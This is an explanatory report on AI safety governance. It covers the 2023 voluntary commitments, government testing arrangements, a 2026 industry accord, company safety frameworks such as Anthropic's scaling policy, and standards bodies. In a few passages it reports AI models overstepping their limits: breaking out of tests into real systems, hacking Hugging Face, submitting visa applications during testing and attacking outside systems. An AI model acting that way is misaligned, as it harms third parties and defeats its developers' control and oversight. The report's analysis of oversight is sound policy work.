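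A company earned a point for an indicator if its own published documents showed that it did what the indicator described. The researchers counted only documents they had found by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Random scoring would produce about 50 per cent agreement, so 76 per cent is roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. For example, it is hard to say what would prove that a company was "empowering trust and safety teams".

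The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45. The two extra months are unlikely to explain that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better.

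Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned all three points. The low scores are worrying because a company cannot get stolen weights back. Companies also have their best excuse for saying little here, since a detailed description of their security would help a thief. But for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The promise hardly applied to some of the eleven, which develop few models of their own.

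The highest scores also need some caution. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 passed by default because they made no models that produce either. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because each had signed a memorandum that let a federal body, the AI Safety Institute, test its models.

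The study's average score of 53 per cent reflects public evidence, not the share of promises that companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and received no credit for them. A company could also score better than its conduct warranted. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

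It is even harder to say whether the pledges changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that had not signed. King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's voluntary code with non-members because a law required every large plant to report its emissions. No comparable public record covers AI developers. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges fit the kind of business each signatory runs. They also recommended that pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them and require the company to publish it, for instance in a report six months after signing.

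### Government testing before release

The AI Safety Institute's memoranda gave someone outside the company a chance to examine a model before its public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute, which is part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models, though many people had expected it to turn away from safety. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

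Under these agreements CAISI can evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and carry out related research. The work needs experienced staff, and the centre's leadership was unsettled at the time. Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days. Officials may also learn from an evaluation that a model is dangerous without gaining any power to stop its release.

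On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing AI models before release. Developers could let officials examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a planned launch. Anthropic's Mythos prompted the order. The company had withheld the model from the public because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments.

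An early draft had allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies had pushed for 14. If a developer replaces its best model every six months and a finished model has to sit idle during testing, 90 days would use up half of the six months, 30 days about a sixth and 14 days about a thirteenth. The developer would probably lose less time than this, since it can keep preparing for the launch while officials run their tests.

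The White House nearly announced the order some weeks earlier, but held off after David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, phoned the president to warn that it would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. When Trump later signed it, Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, called it an "important step forward". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, also welcomed it, but wanted the government to have the power to block releases that threaten national security. The order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

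### Two Anthropic models under export controls

In the same month, however, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which "effectively" took them off the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company could offer them again. Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. A developer that sells a model over the internet to customers in many countries would struggle to comply, which may be why the controls stopped sales altogether.

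This makes the testing system less voluntary than the executive order suggests. A developer may decline to submit a model, but it now knows that officials who are worried about the model have another way to keep it from customers. A developer that refuses a 30-day test could lose more than 30 days of sales. Frontier developers have more reason to be cautious than DNA suppliers did, because the government has already used its power on a frontier developer, whereas DNA suppliers only expected legislation.

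Losing the right to sell a new model is a large penalty, but developers cannot judge how likely it is or how to avoid it unless officials explain which model abilities would lead them to act. The threat could also discourage openness, as legal risk may have done among nanomaterial makers.

Officials were already alarmed by Mythos, so they may have treated its successor as a special case. Other launches that summer went ahead without any reported controls. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. These companies may have cooperated because they thought testing was useful, or because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. Either way, a government that relies on such a power can be harder on a company it dislikes than on one it favours,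 and outsiders have no published rule for judging its decisions.

### The framework that the White House withheld

The executive order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for the new system. A White House official said they had finished by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

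Under the order, the framework should explain how a developer and the government decide whether a model under development is covered. It should also set the terms of officials' access, including how they protect the company's secrets, and identify the "trusted partners" who may use a model early.

The order also classified the method for measuring a model's hacking abilities and the threshold at which the system covers a model. Secrecy about the method is easy to defend, because a published test could help attackers or let a developer train a model to pass it. Keeping the threshold secret is more awkward, since a company cannot plan around a limit it does not know, though officials may share it with developers "as appropriate".

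The framework itself was not classified, but the official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, went to Washington to review it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

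Some of the details may need protection, but there seems to be little reason to withhold a list of what companies have agreed to do. Without that list, outsiders cannot check the commitments in this framework even to the limited extent that Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 promises. The three companies that commented early also had a chance to shape rules that their smaller competitors had not yet seen.

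### The accord of 29 September

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day.

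The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The accord began as Zuckerberg's idea, and he wrote the first version of rules that his company would have to follow. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he started thinking about it a week earlier at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch, while Huang gathered support. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

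Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had signed the 2023 promises and scored higher on them than Nvidia. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. The government therefore has two overlapping arrangements, and neither covers all of the largest American developers.

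Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
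2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and some were already planning an industry body for that purpose. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

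The separate route to the board could be useful. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The concerns went unheeded. A director who had received the same warning could have asked the chief executive what the company was doing about it. But a committee can help only if the internal team is free to report bad news and the directors are willing to delay a profitable product.

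### What the accord leaves open

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. He said that the companies understood they had "to self-police" and that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. He also promised that day that the government would not limit the development of AI. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against one that publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not.

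The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes to be hired again a reason to be lenient. It does not specify what qualifications the auditor needs, how much access the company must provide, or whether the auditor can have other business with the company.

Companies on American stock exchanges use a similar set of layers for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a committee of independent directors. But financial auditing has three safeguards that the AI accord lacks. Audit firms work to published accounting rules, companies must publish the auditors' opinion, and a body that Congress created in 2002 after a series of scandals inspects the audit firms.

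Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. This protects trade secrets and keeps details from people who could use them in an attack. But competitors also learn nothing from the audit, whereas in the example of two developers, an inspector could sometimes get both to be careful by telling each about the other. Even a short public statement that a company had passed or failed would help, if all six companies used the same test.

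Supporters see the accord as a reasonable beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

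Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it becomes expensive. Robin Jia, a colleague of Narayanan's, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Amodei signed the accord but said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

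Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. This helps explain how six rivals agreed on a text within about a week, and it suggests that signing required them to change little. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, but the accord cannot be credited for that decision because nobody had signed it yet.

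### From promises to dates

Trump put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of the government's side, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said the model had submitted visa applications during testing. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This language is stronger than the accord's, but the warning has little force until companies know the consequences of ignoring it.

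The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

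The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published these dates:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; appoint an outside auditor; announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

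The dates meet part of what Wang and colleagues had asked for, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day if the company names the auditor. They also show that the six were still taking part two months after the ceremony. A broader pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in December.

But the timetable covers only the first steps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

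The deadlines are also in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so it may have little beyond paperwork to review at its first meeting. If each company writes its own minimum standards, the accord could repeat a weakness of the chemical industry's code, which let each member decide how much to achieve.

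## Companies' own safety frameworks

Each of the six companies that signed the September accord had already published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The 2023 White House pledges applied much the same measures to a model regardless of what it could do. Under a safety framework, the strictest measures apply only if tests find a dangerous capability, so a company can make demanding promises about models that do not exist yet.

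### The if-then design

This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. If a model has a particular dangerous ability, then its developer must add stronger protections or stop. The level of ability that triggers the response is called a capability threshold.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, collected examples of companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human help once connected to the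 right equipment. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing the model.

People can accept such a promise without agreeing on when the danger will arrive, as long as they agree on what would count as dangerous and what to do about it. Suppose one company director sees a 90 per cent chance that the next model will be able to help a novice make a weapon, while another sees a 5 per cent chance. They are unlikely to agree on whether to stop work today, but both might promise to hold the model back for three months if it has that ability. If the delay would cost $1 billion, the worried director expects the promise to cost $900 million and thinks it worth the money. The sceptic expects it to cost $50 million and considers that cheap insurance.

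The same arithmetic explains why the company may not keep its promise. The sceptic signed because he expected never to pay. If the test comes back positive, the company must pay the whole $1 billion at once, probably while rivals are close behind, and everyone there then has a reason to look for loopholes.

An if-then commitment also needs a test with a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of its quick tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, in May 2025, and found the cost reasonable. But it concluded that it had a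 weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because it was uncertain about the risk itself.

### From one policy to twenty signatories

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would reach them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

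In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The White House pledges of 2023 contained no such promise. However, each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories still had none.

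None of the twelve came from a Chinese company, although the Beijing developer Zhipu had signed in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of promises, the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. These commitments are closer to the White House pledges than to a safety framework, because they set no threshold at which a company would have to stop. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, came closer to the if-then design in 2025 with a framework that had "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks.

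The twelve frameworks in METR's comparison share a vocabulary but differ in what they contain:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

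Only six companies had conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (a developer in the United Arab Emirates) and Microsoft. Cohere had conditions for neither. The table records only whether a company addressed a subject, not how well.

Companies also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack. Suppose a rival has already released a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, and a second model explains it equally well. Against a 2021 baseline, the second model is as dangerous as the first. On a literal reading of Meta's wording, the second model would not meet the threshold,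 because its help is no longer unique. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold where the company first set it, whatever rivals release later.

### One threshold, from test to decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a company gets from a test to a decision. The danger is that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other dangerous ability arrives before anyone has prepared for it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

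1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest rate it has sustained on that basis over at least three generations of models.
2. Automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

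Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would gain about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

In a public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was just below double, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up of more than double seemed "plausible".

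METR, which read the private version, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, and it is hard to imagine a measurement precise enough to tell the two apart. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public material and came to the opposite view about where the company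 stood in November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Other outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes this to the company's concern that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason for keeping a research method secret, particularly when the danger is speed. But it also means that stronger evidence for this danger is less likely to be made public.

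On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its share sale. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what current ones had done. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the company did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, which may explain why the clearest statement appeared in the filing.

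Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for evidence that tends to come too late. In an earlier version of the filing, the company acknowledged that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it means, how much faster it expects them to make its research, or when.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to completing ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-equipped thieves. The company must also keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It must systematically assess how its models tend to behave, and become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It must publish reports on all of this and submit them to at least one independent reviewer.

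None of these measures is a halt. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. Under these, a developer would have to make a strong case that not even a state-backed thief or its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following them on its own. In its November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

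### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured the same twelve frameworks against practice in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, from the French non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria in four groups and gave each company a percentage on each, with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

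Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. To find out how much of the shortfall the companies could make up straight away, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54 per cent:

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
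|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. Any of the twelve could appoint a senior risk officer now, yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies would find it harder to improve their risk analysis by copying one another, because even the best company does poorly. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of.

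Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are unsurprising when the criteria come from industries with decades of accidents behind them. Their more damaging finding is that the frameworks are vaguely worded. Many companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. An outsider therefore cannot predict what such a company would do, or establish afterwards that it broke a commitment.

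A high score does not guarantee careful conduct. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge as a limitation that companies' actual practice may differ from their documented commitments. Less than three months after receiving the highest score, Anthropic rewrote its promise to halt.

Precise promises can also make a company look worse, because people can see when it breaks them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no lapses to report. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were poor ones. It may well be right, though the change also made the deadline easier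 to meet.

Conversely, a company with a thin policy may behave well. Cohere's framework deals mainly with everyday harms such as malware and insecure code, which may be reasonable for a developer whose models are not among the most capable. OpenAI paused its training after its agents attacked outside systems, and people would have judged it on that decision whatever its framework contained. State laws now require some developers to publish frameworks and allow fines for breaking them. These laws may widen the gap between what companies write and what they do, because making promises more binding also gives companies' lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may".

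### Promises that depend on rivals

The three best-known frameworks all make some allowance for what competitors do:

| Framework | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of the protections that it recommends for the industry |
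| Anthropic, February 2026 onwards | Anthropic has a significant lead, or every close rival can show that it has contained the risk | Anthropic delays its most capable models until they are safe enough |

Before relaxing anything under its clause, OpenAI would "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions are better than relaxing safeguards without announcing it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, objected more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

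The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example of two developers, the second to go fast added much less to the chance of disaster than the first. A company that looks only at its own contribution can nearly always find that it is small once another developer has gone first. If five companies reason this way, the most careless developer in the world sets the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies' standards could weaken together in this way.

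Google DeepMind justifies its condition by saying that some protections do little for society unless everyone adopts them. This is a good argument about misuse, because a developer achieves less by guarding its own model if a terrorist can get the same instructions from a rival's unguarded model or download a rival's weights. But the argument is poor when applied to accidents, since a developer that stops its own agents from breaking into a hospital's computers benefits the hospital whatever other developers do.

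Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, whatever other companies did. PC Gamer quoted this wording when Anthropic dropped it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old policy tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a delay in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them.

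This leaves out the most likely situation, in which rivals are close behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic left it out deliberately, arguing that if one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also gave practical reasons. No single company could provide some of the protections it had planned for later models, and the research organisation RAND had said that one security standard was "currently not possible". The US government was also unwilling to regulate. In a statement that Firstpost reported, the company cited "heightened competition". Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

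The new policy replaces the required halt with disclosure. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must acknowledge the risk, explain the comparison, and get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. For other risk reports, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

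Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything, and he asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic could not. If companies know that a promise will last only until it becomes hard to keep, they cannot rely on it when deciding whether to be careful. This matters most for developers that would be careful if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

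A policy for a young technology has to change, and a company that could never correct a bad threshold would write very cautious ones. But it is hard to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the policy. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which helps, but it can put a new version into force on the day it publishes it. It revised the definition of its automated research threshold in April and again in July 2026. In April it clarified that only doubling the pace of progress would count, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Both changes fit that aim, but they also made the threshold harder to meet in the months before the company met it.

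Anthropic dropped its promise to halt nine months before that November declaration. The old policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration and required Anthropic to have safeguards in place before continuing. The declaration was about future models, so the old rule might not have stopped anything yet, but under it the company would now be preparing to meet the requirement or to stop. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

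On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. No incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

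The policy permits such a delay but did not require it, so Anthropic was more careful than it had to be in the first real test of the new version. The delay may also have hurt the company less than its own argument about competition implied. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic's general record did not persuade critics. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe developer.

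Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a far longer wait. Anthropic may extend the six-week delay if it judges that the safety work has not gone well enough by January.

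## Standards bodies, from formal committees to the companies' own plan

A company that writes its own safety framework decides what counts as dangerous and can later change that decision. With a technical standard, a committee decides what counts as dangerous, and every company that adopts the standard works from the same text. Standards bodies have long written standards for products like shipping containers. They rely on wide agreement, which takes time, so people who want standards for frontier AI have been looking for a faster way to write them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a body of their own.

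### How a formal standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write international AI standards through a joint committee. Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards organisation. A document normally goes through five steps:

1. A member proposes a standard, and the committee votes on whether to start work.
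2. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it after comments from the committee.
3. The national organisations invite comments on a full draft and vote on it, usually over 12 weeks.
4. The working group answers the comments, which may mean rewriting parts of the text.
5. The members vote on the final text, and ISO publishes it.

In either vote, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If all 45 participating countries on the AI committee voted yes or no and nobody else voted, a draft with 33 votes for and 12 against would fail, because 12 is more than a quarter of 45. Drafters therefore try to settle objections before a vote, which is slow, but governments trust the resulting standards.

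Developing a standard at ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* A developer that replaces its best model every six months would go through three to six generations in that time. ISO also has faster procedures, including one in which it considers a specification that an outside organisation has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think even these are slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the text they want.

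Companies already have a lot of influence in the ordinary process. Each country has one vote, and some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. One said that these companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. But OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent.

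AI companies have little commercial reason to agree on a safety standard, because a model works without one and the standard mainly protects other people. Railway companies, by contrast, agree on a common gauge without being forced to, because their trains cannot otherwise run on each other's track.

### The European committee's missed deadline

The European Union's AI Act relies on formal standards to supply the details of some of its rules. For example, the Act requires an AI system for a high-risk use to be accurate and robust, but does not specify how a company should measure either. Once the European Commission has approved a European standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law.

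In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work went to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The committee follows much the same steps as ISO, but larger countries' votes count for more.

JTC 21 missed the deadline. Its experts had begun filling in the details of the Act before legislators agreed on the final text. They could reuse only some ISO documents. ISO's guidance on managing AI risk, for instance, mostly covers risks to the organisation using the system, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. The first of the requested drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment at the end of October 2025, six months after the whole set had been due.

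That same month, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could be published without a final vote. Under this plan the main standards are due in the last quarter of 2026, 17 to 20 months late. The Commission must still assess each one before companies can rely on it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can change the dates in the Act.

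These standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not frontier models as such. Until a European standard exists for general-purpose models, developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts finished it in July 2025 after about ten months of work.

### Settled matters and leading-edge ones

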